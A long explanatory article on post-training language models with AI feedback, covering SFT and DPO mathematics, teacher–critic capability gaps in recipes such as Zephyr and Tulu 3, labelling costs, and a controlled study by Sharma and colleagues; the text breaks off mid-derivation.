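# Pairing a weaker teacher with a stronger critic when language models are trained on AI feedback

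## What the teacher and the critic each do in training

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. People can supply both, but they are slow and expensive, so many developers now get both from other language models.

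The model in training is the *student*. In the first stage, it imitates answers written by a *teacher* model. In the second, a *critic* model compares candidate answers, and developers use its choices to train the student further. The teacher and critic can be the same model, but developers have often used GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as the teacher and GPT-4, its stronger successor, as the critic. The difference in ability between critic and teacher is the *capability gap*.

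### One prompt through both stages

Given the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", the teacher might write three sentences that recommend blotting, salt and cold water. The prompt and this answer together make a *demonstration*. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the student to reproduce the answer token by token. At each position, the student receives the prompt and the teacher's tokens so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training step then raises the probability of the token the teacher used. After some thousands of demonstrations on many subjects, the student answers questions in roughly the teacher's manner and is called the SFT model.

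The second stage needs two different answers to compare. Models pick each token partly at random, so the SFT model can supply both by answering the same prompt twice. Real recipes often use new prompts at this stage, but this example reuses the wine stain. One answer says to blot the stain and rinse it with cold water. The other says to pour on hot water, which can set the stain. The critic receives the prompt, both answers and instructions on what counts as good, and picks the better answer. The result is a *preference pair*, which is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. A training step then makes the student a little more likely to write the chosen answer and a little less likely to write the rejected one.

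Preference labels from a critic are *AI feedback*. Training on them is often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), after the older RLHF, in which humans judge the outputs. Reinforcement learning trains a model using rewards for what it did, without showing it what it should have done.

### The mathematics of the two stages

Each kind of training lowers a *loss*, a number that is high when the student does badly. For SFT it is

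$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the teacher's answer, θ is the student's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all demonstrations. The student assigns the whole answer a probability of $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which the logarithm turns into a sum with one term per token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0, and the tokens the student found least likely have the strongest effect on training.

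A preference label comes with no target text to copy, so it needs a model of what a preference is. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

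The subscripts *w* and *l* mark the winning and losing answers, and ≻ means "is preferred to". The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Developers can fit these scores with a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. They train it on preference pairs to make the critic's choices as probable as possible.

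The student's task is then to write answers that score well, without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The symbol π stands for a "policy", which here means a model that assigns probabilities to answers. $\pi_\theta$ is the current student, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy from the end of the first stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. It is the average, over answers the student writes, of the logarithm of the student's probability for an answer divided by the frozen copy's. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the student could drift toward odd text that the reward model overrates. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this objective in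 earlier work, repeatedly samples answers from the student, scores them with the reward model and updates the student in small, bounded steps toward the better ones.

Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, which they published as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The objective above has an exact solution: the best student gives each answer its old SFT probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that everything adds up to one. Turned around, this says that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the best student is than the SFT model to write it, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so when one score is subtracted from the other the constant disappears. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

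$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *h* measures how far the student has raised an answer's probability above the SFT model's. The *margin*, *m*, is β times the difference between the chosen answer's *h* and the rejected one's, so it grows as training favors the chosen answer. No separate reward model is needed.

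Small numbers make the update concrete. Suppose the student knows only four answers to the wine question, and the critic has preferred A to B. Let β be 0.1. At the start the student and the SFT model are identical, so the fraction is 1 for both answers, *h* is 0, and the margin is 0. The loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The DPO push on each pair has strength β times the probability that the current margin gives to the wrong verdict, here 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With a learning rate of 10 (far too large for a real model, but the movement shows), A's weight goes up by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, and B's goes down by the same factor. After rescaling:

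| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A: blot, then cold water (chosen) | 20% | 35.3% |
| B: hot water (rejected) | 50% | 32.5% |
| C: vague but harmless | 29% | 31.1% |
| D: excellent, names the right cleaning agent | 1% | 1.1% |

The margin is now 0.1 and the loss 0.644. The next update on this pair would be slightly smaller, because the student already favors A. D, the best of the four answers, has hardly moved because it was not in the pair. In a real network, answers share parameters, so training toward A also raises similar answers, possibly including D.

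### Four roles, and fewer models

The pipeline has two other roles besides the teacher and the critic. The *response generator* writes the candidate answers that the critic compares. The *evaluator* judges the finished student, usually by comparing its answers with those of a fixed reference model; the share of comparisons the student wins is its *win rate*. The critic and the evaluator both judge answers, but only the critic's judgments are used in training.

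"Teacher", "critic" and "evaluator" are roles, and one model can fill several of them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) use the terms this way in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. In some of their training runs, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, wrote one of the two answers in every preference pair, chose between the two, and graded the trained student. They used the same model as critic and evaluator so that the test would reward the same things as the training. The drawback is that GPT-4 then grades a student that was trained toward GPT-4's own preferences.

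The choice of response generator matters because it affects whether the student learns from its own writing. In the standard setup, the SFT model writes both candidates, so the training text is *on-policy*, meaning that the student wrote it. With DPO this is strictly true only at the start, since developers commonly collect the pairs once and the student changes as it trains on them. Sharma and colleagues instead paired one answer from the teacher with one from the student, because they found that this produced better models. Other recipes could take both answers from models other than the teacher and student, in which case the student would learn from comparisons between texts it might never have written.

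### What a demonstration carries and what a label carries

A demonstration gives the student a complete answer, including things the student would not have come up with. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes SFT as adding "support for new tokens", meaning that tokens that were close to impossible before can become likely. In the wine example, one SFT step on answer D at a tenth of the earlier learning rate would raise its probability from 1% to nearly 4%.

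The difference can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the student assigns probability one half to each token of a 200-token demonstration, the demonstration gives the student 200 bits of information. The critic's verdict on a pair of answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, however long the answers are, and less if the verdict was easy to predict. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.3 bits.

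These figures are upper limits, and the amount learned may be smaller. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes a similar calculation for reinforcement learning on long pass-or-fail tasks and gives the same warning. Many of the 200 bits in a demonstration only settle wording, such as the choice between "first" and "to begin with". A single bit about which of two behaviours to prefer can matter a great deal if the student already has both. In the worked update, one bit was enough to move A from second-last place to first. Some explanation like this seems necessary, because reinforcement learning does work on language models despite providing so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from that puzzle.

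Feedback also has an advantage that the bit count misses. A teacher's demonstrations show what to do in situations the teacher gets into. A student that makes an early mistake the teacher never makes is soon writing in a context unlike anything it trained on, and one error leads to the next. Labels on the student's own answers bear on the mistakes it really makes. Thinking Machines compare the two to learning chess: imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom pass through the positions a novice ends up in, while reward-based training is like playing one's own games with no coach and hearing only who won. (Their post also uses "teacher" for a model that grades the student's attempts, which in the terms used here is a critic.)

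A small experiment in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) compared demonstrations with preference labels. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations in a personal style and labelled 500 pairs of answers sampled from Mistral 7B, a small open model. The researchers trained the model on the demonstrations with DITTO, a method that treats each demonstration as better than the model's own attempts, and on the pairs with plain DPO. The pairs did not bring the model to the demonstrated style, because none of the sampled answers was close to it. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations and then sampled pairs from it, labels helped more, but it still took a great many to come near DITTO. The experiment tested one person's taste, with twenty comparisons per setting, and the labels came from a human. The result does fit the arithmetic, though.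 A critic can only choose between the answers it is given, and with D at 1%, only about one pair in fifty would contain it.

The student is less limited by what it can already write when another model writes the answers. If the teacher or a still stronger model supplies the chosen answer, the pair contains a full text that the student might never have written, and DPO raises the probability of that text token by token. The label is still one bit, but the pair now works partly as a demonstration, so a gain from "AI feedback" may come as much from the model that wrote the responses as from the critic.

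### Two things the gap could distort

When the critic is much stronger than the teacher, the first risk is that researchers misjudge how much AI feedback helps. Suppose a student wins 50% of its comparisons after imitating a weak teacher, and 60% after training on a strong critic's feedback. The ten-point gain is real, but it could come from AI feedback as a method, or from bringing in a better model that could have written the demonstrations in the first place. To find out which, researchers can train the same student to imitate the critic's own answers. If that student also reaches 60%, the feedback made up for poor demonstrations and added nothing beyond what imitation would have given. Sharma and colleagues suspected in 2024 that weak demonstrations might explain such gains, and tested this by using a teacher and critic of equal strength. In this first sense, "distortion" is an error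 in what researchers believe about AI feedback, and the student itself may be perfectly good.

In the second sense, the student itself is distorted. It first learns to write like the teacher, and is then rewarded according to the critic's preferences. Where the two disagree, say on how long an answer should be or how confident it should sound, the second stage has to undo some of what the student learned in the first, while the β penalty pulls it back. A win rate would not reveal this distortion, because two students trained differently could reach the same 60% and still differ in their errors, style or willingness to admit doubt. Odd habits in the student and an inflated estimate of the gain from feedback can each occur without the other.

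## How common the pairing is in released training recipes, and why

The pairing of a GPT-3.5 teacher with a GPT-4 critic developed gradually during 2023 from datasets that different groups had built for different purposes.

### From ShareGPT to Zephyr

An early recipe, for the chatbot *Vicuna* (March 2023), had a teacher but no critic. LMSYS, an academic research group, fine-tuned Meta's open base model LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The teacher was therefore the model behind those exchanges, which Sharma and colleagues later identified as GPT-3.5.

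Two months later, *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues in which one copy of ChatGPT played the user and another answered. The simulated user tended to slip into the assistant's role, so the researchers prompted it with personalities and reminders of its purpose. They used GPT-4, which was already available, to write about 300 test questions, but generated the dialogues with the older, cheaper ChatGPT.

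GPT-4 became a critic on a large scale in October 2023 with *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from 63,967 prompts. Four models answered each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for its scores. It read all four answers together to keep the scores consistent, and wrote a critique of each answer in a separate call.

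In the same month a team at the AI company Hugging Face combined the two datasets. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started from Mistral 7B and fine-tuned it on UltraChat. The first attempt got capital letters wrong and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals, filtered out such answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues. It then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, with the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and one of the other three, picked at random, as the rejected one. (The Zephyr paper also uses "teacher" for GPT-4 as scorer, which is the critic in the terms used here.)

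Zephyr drew attention because it was small and cheap to train. Training took a few hours on 16 processors and needed no human labels. On MT-Bench, a test of 160 questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zephyr's teacher, scored 7.94. When the team skipped the demonstrations and applied DPO directly to the base model, the model learned essentially nothing from the feedback. The recipe therefore needed demonstrations from some teacher, and those in UltraChat were already available to download.

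In this recipe, GPT-4 both judged the candidate answers and wrote some of them. Four models drawn from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, so GPT-4 wrote a candidate for nearly a quarter of the prompts. Its answers probably won often, so Zephyr's preference stage included many GPT-4 demonstrations as chosen answers.

### Before and after Zephyr

AI feedback began without a gap in strength between teacher and critic. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) used models from a single Anthropic family for every AI role. A model trained with human feedback to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticized its own answer according to a written principle and revised it, several times over, and the student was fine-tuned on the revisions. In the second stage, the student wrote two answers to each prompt, and a model chose the better one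 according to another principle. The AI labels covered only harmlessness, and people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

By late 2024 the gap between teacher and critic had largely closed in one of the leading open recipes. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. Its developers generally kept existing answers written by people or frontier models, and used GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, to replace answers from weaker models. GPT-4o also wrote solutions to about 220,000 synthetic math problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 35,000 Python programs. For the preference stage, the developers updated the UltraFeedback method by using newer models in the pool, including some answers from the student, and making GPT-4o the critic. The teacher and critic still don't match exactly, since the mix also includes 100,000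 conversations with GPT-4 and much human writing, but GPT-3.5 was no longer the typical teacher.

The newest recipes vary. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small models that the French company Mistral trained with its stronger Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher. The student learns from the probabilities that Medium 3 gives to every possible next token, which are more informative than the one token it would have picked. During preference training, the student writes both answers, and the critic is a reward model that specializes in comparing two answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) names the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 as teachers for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, and builds that model's preference pairs without a critic.

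The older arrangement is also still in use. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI preference data at equal cost. For the AI data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both answers in each pair, and Qwen-3-32B, a model four times its size, chose between them. The chosen answers also served as the demonstrations.

| Recipe | Date | Teacher | Response generators | Critic | Student |
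|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, Constitutional AI | Dec 2022 | Anthropic model revising its own answers | The student | Same model family for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Anthropic models up to 52B |
| LMSYS, Vicuna | Mar 2023 | GPT-3.5, through ShareGPT | None | None | LLaMA 13B |
| Tunstall and colleagues, Zephyr | Oct 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through UltraChat | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B |
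| *Tulu 3* | Nov 2024 | GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, people | A pool of models and the student | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| *Olmo 3*, Think version | Dec 2025 | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | None for the pairs | Olmo 3 7B and 32B |
| *Ministral 3*, Instruct version | Jan 2026 | Mistral Medium 3 | The student | Pairwise reward model | Ministral 3B, 8B and 14B |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2026 | Tülu 3 8B, SFT version | The same 8B model | Qwen-3-32B | Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B |

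The gap between teacher and critic shrank from a full model generation in Zephyr to very little in Tülu 3. Ministral 3 uses the strong general-purpose model as the teacher instead of as the critic. The specialized reward model is hard to place on the same scale because it ranks answers rather than writing them. The gap reappears in the 2026 budget study.

Seven recipes are too few to estimate what percentage use the pairing. Published recipes also come mostly from open-model developers and academics, while the companies behind the most popular chatbots seldom describe their data in this detail. A recipe's popularity also doesn't show that it works for the reason its developers give. Zephyr might have improved because GPT-4's judgments were informative, because GPT-4's own answers were among the chosen ones, or because almost any text better than UltraChat would have helped. In each case,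 the result would have been a good model whose recipe many others copied.

### Old answers, new judges

The best-documented explanation is that demonstration datasets become outdated. Developers can download existing demonstrations, but to get new labels they have to use a critic, and they naturally choose a recent one. In 2024 Sharma and colleagues listed ShareGPT, Alpaca, Self-Instruct and UltraChat as datasets with answers from GPT-3.5-era models. They urged the field to put version numbers on such datasets and regenerate them as better models appeared.

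Reusing older demonstrations is still normal. *Tulu 3* released 939,344 of them in November 2024, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) trained on the same mixture a year and a half later. The 8B generator in the budget study was also trained on it. These demonstrations were close to the best available in 2024, but anyone who now combines them with a 2026 critic reopens the gap between teacher and critic without having chosen to.

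The dataset's age explains less about Zephyr's use of a weaker teacher. UltraChat was only five months old when Hugging Face used it, and GPT-4 was older than the dataset. Size is the more likely reason. UltraChat's dialogues average 1,467 tokens and total about 2.2 billion, while GPT-4's critiques for UltraFeedback, at 143 tokens each, total about 37 million, not counting the rationales. The price per token matters a great deal when the text is sixty times as long. But the Zephyr team kept only about one dialogue in seven, so a much smaller set from a better teacher might have worked just as well.

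The Tülu 3 developers showed that a team can remove the gap between teacher and critic if it is willing to pay for new data. They replaced weak demonstrations and generated new answers and labels for UltraFeedback's prompts.

### A design borrowed from human feedback

The two-stage design is older than AI feedback. Bai and colleagues write that their second stage "mimics RLHF", with a model replacing the people who judged harmlessness. Tunstall and colleagues follow the stages of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 recipe for training on human demonstrations and preferences.

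The division of labor makes sense for human annotators. They may lack the knowledge or incentive to write thousands of detailed, correct answers, but they can often recognize a good one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is why human preference labels add so much to human demonstrations. Even if the same person supplies both, the labels reflect a higher standard than the demonstrations do.

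Judging answers may not be easier than producing them for language models. Sharma and colleagues cite work in which models are often better at producing answers than at choosing between them. If so, a developer who uses GPT-4 only as a judge is not using its stronger skill.

Imitation of RLHF explains why there are two stages, but not why a different and stronger model runs the second. Constitutional AI copied the two-stage design too, but used models from a single family. Developers prefer a strong critic because they expect more capable models to give better labels. Bai and colleagues found that more capable models were considerably better at identifying harmful answers, and that large models improved further when they reasoned before choosing. Cui and colleagues cite the same trend as one advantage of AI feedback. Developers who accept this have a reason to buy access to the best critic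 available, whichever model wrote the demonstrations.

### What a label costs

Using the expensive model only for labels saves less money than it seems to, because a critic has to read what it judges and providers charge for input as well as output. Price is another common explanation for the pairing because a label can be a single character, while a demonstration runs to hundreds of tokens.

Let the prompt be *x* tokens long and each answer *L* tokens. The critic also reads *r* tokens of grading instructions and writes *v* tokens, including any reasoning before its verdict. If a written token costs ρ times as much as one the model reads, then, in units of one token read, the same model charges

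$$\text{demonstration} = x + \rho L, \qquad \text{label} = x + 2L + r + \rho v$$

A label costs more than writing an answer whenever $2L + r + \rho v > \rho L$. For Qwen-3-32B, Banerjee and colleagues used prices of 29 cents per million tokens read and 59 cents per million written, so ρ is about 2. Reading two answers then costs about as much as writing one, and a label also requires reading the instructions and writing the verdict, so it practically always costs more.

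A higher ρ makes the critic's label relatively cheaper. If ρ is 4, the instructions take 300 tokens, and answers average 305 tokens, as they do in UltraFeedback, the label is cheaper as long as the critic writes fewer than about 78 tokens. That is enough for a bare verdict but not for a paragraph of reasoning. UltraFeedback's critiques total 572 tokens per prompt, almost twice the length of one answer, although DPO doesn't use them. Scoring four answers in one reading spreads the cost over up to six pairs, but Zephyr took only one pair from each prompt.

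The budget study's helpfulness data cost about one cent per pair, against an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. The human estimate comes from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 40,000 samples. A ratio of about 130 to 1 explains why developers replaced human judges with models. It does not show that a model's label is cheaper than a model's demonstration, and the breakdown of the study's costs suggests that the label costs more. The first two rows below are the study's own figures for 105,882 pairs, and the other two are calculated from its token counts and prices.

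| Work | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model writes the conversations and both answers | 273 million | 24 million | $15.56 |
| Qwen-3-32B judges each pair 32 times | 958 million | 1,313 million | $1,052.67 |
| Qwen-3-32B judges each pair once | 30 million | 41 million | about $33 |
| Qwen-3-32B does all the writing instead of the 8B model | 273 million | 24 million | about $93 |

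Judging accounted for more than 98% of the spending, much of it on repeated votes. The researchers collected 32 votes per pair, shuffling the order of the answers, and kept the majority verdict. Individual votes agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on average, so one vote per pair would have produced most of the same labels. Even that would have cost twice as much as the small model's writing, because each vote took about 390 written tokens, while the small model wrote only about 220 for the conversation and both answers.

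The last row shows that the larger model could have written the pairs for less than a tenth of what it cost to judge them, so cost did not force the researchers to use a weak generator. This assumes that the larger model would have written at the same length. A model that reasons before answering might write several times more, but that would still have cost less than the judging.

The weak generator may have limited how much the models improved. Models trained on the AI-made data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then stalled. Olmo 3 7B's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level. Human data overtook the AI data on helpfulness for two of the three students, but only at $13,000. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the quality of the AI data limited the gains, since one 8B model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it.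 They suggest that a more capable generator might help, but they did not test this. If they are right, the generator limited the results but accounted for less than 2% of the budget.

Larger projects also spend substantial sums on critics. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the GPT-4o labelling for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000. That is nearly four cents for each of the 271,000 prompts in the 8B recipe, with four answers per prompt scored on four qualities.

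Comparing answers takes even more compute when the student keeps producing new ones during reinforcement learning. Scoring eight answers to one prompt individually takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28. For this reason, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) mainly uses judges that score answers one at a time.

### Terms of use, hidden reasoning and the student's own text

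Providers' restrictions on training on their models' outputs cannot explain why developers in 2023 paired GPT-3.5 as teacher with GPT-4 as critic. Both models belonged to OpenAI, and GPT-4's labels are outputs just as its answers are. A provider that allowed training on labels but not on answers would give developers a reason to split the roles, but whether this explains any existing recipe is conjecture. The Tülu 3 developers ended up with a better teacher because of caution about data rights. They dropped ShareGPT, whose users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations, and replaced it with GPT-4 conversations from WildChat.

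Hidden reasoning is a more plausible cause for recent models. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, and a provider can withhold those steps. A student then cannot imitate them, but the model can still grade other models' work. That would favor pairing an open teacher with a stronger closed critic. However, the one relevant case in the table did not use this pairing. The Olmo 3 developers found too few models with open reasoning to fill a pool of response generators, and they dropped the critic when building preference pairs for their reasoning model.

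The last explanation is that a critic can respond to the student's own mistakes, and there is good evidence that this helps. In the Tülu 3 experiments, preference data that included the student's answers produced better models than data from other models alone. Mistral's engineers found that judging fresh answers throughout training worked significantly better than using a fixed set of pairs. It also let them automatically count any answer that fell into an endless loop as a loss, and such faults are visible only in the student's own answers.

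This is a strong reason to have a critic, but it applies even if the critic is no stronger than the teacher. It does not apply to Zephyr, because UltraFeedback was completed before the student existed and so contains none of the student's answers.

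## A controlled experiment that gave teacher and critic the same strength

The Zephyr team never trained a student to imitate GPT-4, so it could not tell how much of the improvement from GPT-4's feedback would have come from using a better teacher alone. Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute ran that comparison in early 2024. Three of them had helped invent DPO the year before.

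### One list of prompts and two uses for GPT-4

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether a strong model produces a better student by answering every prompt or by judging two answers to each. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, using only conversations with a single question and answer. Each prompt came with an answer from GPT-3.5, and they had GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) and the first version of Anthropic's Claude answer the same prompts. This gave them three sets of demonstrations that differed only in which model had written the answers.

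In the runs without feedback, the student imitated an answer to every prompt. In the runs with feedback, it imitated answers to 10% of the prompts, about 4,600, and the other 41,400 were used for preference pairs. Having fewer answers to imitate probably did little to handicap the runs with feedback, because the researchers had found that the win rate of Llama 7B rose quickly with the first demonstrations and hardly at all after 10%.

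Each preference pair held one answer from the teacher and one from the student after SFT. The critic, either GPT-4 or Claude, replied only with the letter of the one it preferred. Its instructions included a worked example with two descriptions of an ophthalmologist, one sensible and one a joke. The student then trained on the pairs with DPO for three epochs, with a β of 0.05.

The final test used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions that do not overlap with the training prompts. The critic also served as the evaluator, comparing the student's answer to each instruction with one from text-davinci-003, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3. Using the same model and prompt for both roles should have favored the runs with feedback.

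The students came from five families of open models: Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek. All were released in 2023 or the first weeks of 2024 and are weak by the standards of late 2026.

### Four combinations of teacher and feedback

| Teacher | Strong critic | What the student trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 46,000 GPT-3.5 answers | The baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 or Claude | 4,600 GPT-3.5 answers, then 41,400 pairs of a GPT-3.5 answer and a student answer | Gains of over 10 points, but far less for Llama 7B with GPT-4 as critic |
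| GPT-4 or Claude | None | 46,000 answers from the strong model | As good as GPT-3.5 demonstrations plus feedback, or better, for every student |
| GPT-4 or Claude | The same model as the teacher | 4,600 answers from the strong model, then 41,400 pairs of a strong-model answer and a student answer | Little or no better than the strong model's demonstrations alone |

After DPO with GPT-4 as critic, Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its comparisons. The researchers report that DPO added 14.43 points, so the student must have started at about 57%, assuming that both figures describe the same run. They estimate that GPT-4's demonstrations gave an advantage of roughly 20 points, which implies a win rate in the high seventies. A developer who used GPT-4 only as a critic would therefore have paid for 41,400 judgements and got a worse student than one who had asked GPT-4 to write the answers.

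That result is the most solid in the study because it held for every base model and both strong models, in a test that favored feedback. We can also use it to answer the practical question without a theory of why feedback works.

The further result, that feedback adds almost nothing once the teacher is as strong as the critic, calls for more caution. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 77% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two such students is uncertain by about four points either way. A three-point gain from feedback in a single student could therefore have gone undetected. The pattern across several base models makes a large gain unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Sharma and colleagues also collected only one set of answers per teacher, because repeating the collection was too expensive.

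A ceiling effect also accounts for part of the difference, because win rates cannot pass 100% and equal improvements therefore add fewer points near the top. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Mistral 7B's rise from 57% to 71% is a gain of 0.63 in the hidden score. The same gain from 77% would lift the win rate to about 86%, or nine points instead of fourteen. A nine-point gain would still have been easy to see, so the ceiling alone cannot explain a gain close to zero.

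The published test that used Claude as both teacher and critic covers only one student model, Llama 7B. Feedback from Claude did not improve that model, and training it to imitate Claude's answers to every prompt worked better.

### Llama 7B and the swapped preference data

Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback even when GPT-3.5 was the teacher. Sharma and colleagues considered whether Llama 7B's answers were too poor for it to learn anything from comparisons between them, or whether the model itself was unable to make use of the comparisons. To find out, they trained Llama 7B on the preference pairs made with Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on the pairs made with Llama 7B's.

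| Student | Win rate with pairs containing Llama 7B's answers | Win rate with pairs containing Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Either student scored 2.6 points higher when trained on Mistral 7B's answers than on Llama 7B's, a difference about the size of the measurement error. The choice of student made a difference of 23.5 points. The researchers concluded that a model's ability to learn from preferences may depend more on the base model than on which model wrote the answers. They hypothesize that the limit lies in the model's internal representations.

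The swap changed only half of each pair, however. Ecosyste.ms' *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Language Models*, a catalogue copy of the guide to the study's code, lists GPT-3.5's ShareGPT answer as the default comparison for the student's answer, so both sets of pairs contained the same GPT-3.5 answers. Wherever GPT-4 preferred the GPT-3.5 answer to both students' answers, the swap replaced one rejected answer with another.

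Replacing rejected answers generally seems to matter little. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers and measured its win rate with a later version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. When they always chose the best available answer and varied the quality of the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When they always rejected the worst answer and improved the chosen one, it rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. If GPT-3.5's answers won most of the comparisons in the swap test, we would expect the two sets of pairs to produce similar scores.

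The swap still rules out the explanation that pairs containing Llama 7B's answers were uninformative, because Mistral 7B gained about 12 points from them. Llama 7B could not learn from them, at least not in three passes with these settings. A strong critic was therefore not enough for a large gain, and Sharma and colleagues name a capable base model as a necessary condition alongside the capability gap.

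### The same feedback through PPO

In the final version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues added an experiment with PPO. It addresses a possible objection that the study never tested reinforcement learning proper, since DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. They used Mistral 7B as the student, GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic.

The researchers first trained a reward model on the pairs they had used for DPO. It agreed with GPT-4 on 84% of 512 held-out pairs. To save computation in the PPO stage, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

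PPO changed the win rate by −0.9, 1.8, 2.3, 2.5 and 3.4 points across the five settings the researchers tested, while DPO had gained 14.43 points from the same pairs. The researchers suspect that their limited computing budget held PPO back. There is some evidence for this, since the best result came from the highest learning rate they tried and a higher one may work better. However, even the best gain is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

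Another possible cause, which the study does not test, is the choice of training pairs. The reward model was trained on comparisons between GPT-3.5's answers and the student's, but during PPO it had to rank the student's answers against each other. A reward model can do well on the first task by recognizing GPT-3.5's style and still rank two of the student's answers poorly. This would fit the results, in which the reward model's scores rose under almost every setting while the win rate barely moved.

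The PPO experiment confirms that imitating GPT-4 worked better than this particular use of GPT-4's feedback on a student of the weak teacher. Nobody in the study ran PPO on a student that had imitated GPT-4, so it remains unknown whether scoring fresh answers would have improved such a student.

### When the critic has written half of every pair

The design of the pairs also affects the central result. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, every pair contained one answer from GPT-4 and one from a much weaker student. Sharma and colleagues describe the students' answers as substantially poorer. GPT-4 probably chose its own answer in the great majority of pairs, although the study gives no figure. If so, a developer could have produced most of the same labels without a critic by always marking GPT-4's answer as better. If GPT-4 had chosen its own answer 95% of the time, each label would have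 provided less than a third of a bit of information on average.

DPO on such pairs comes close to ordinary imitation, and the reason is visible in its update rule. For one pair with margin *m*, the gradient of the DPO loss is

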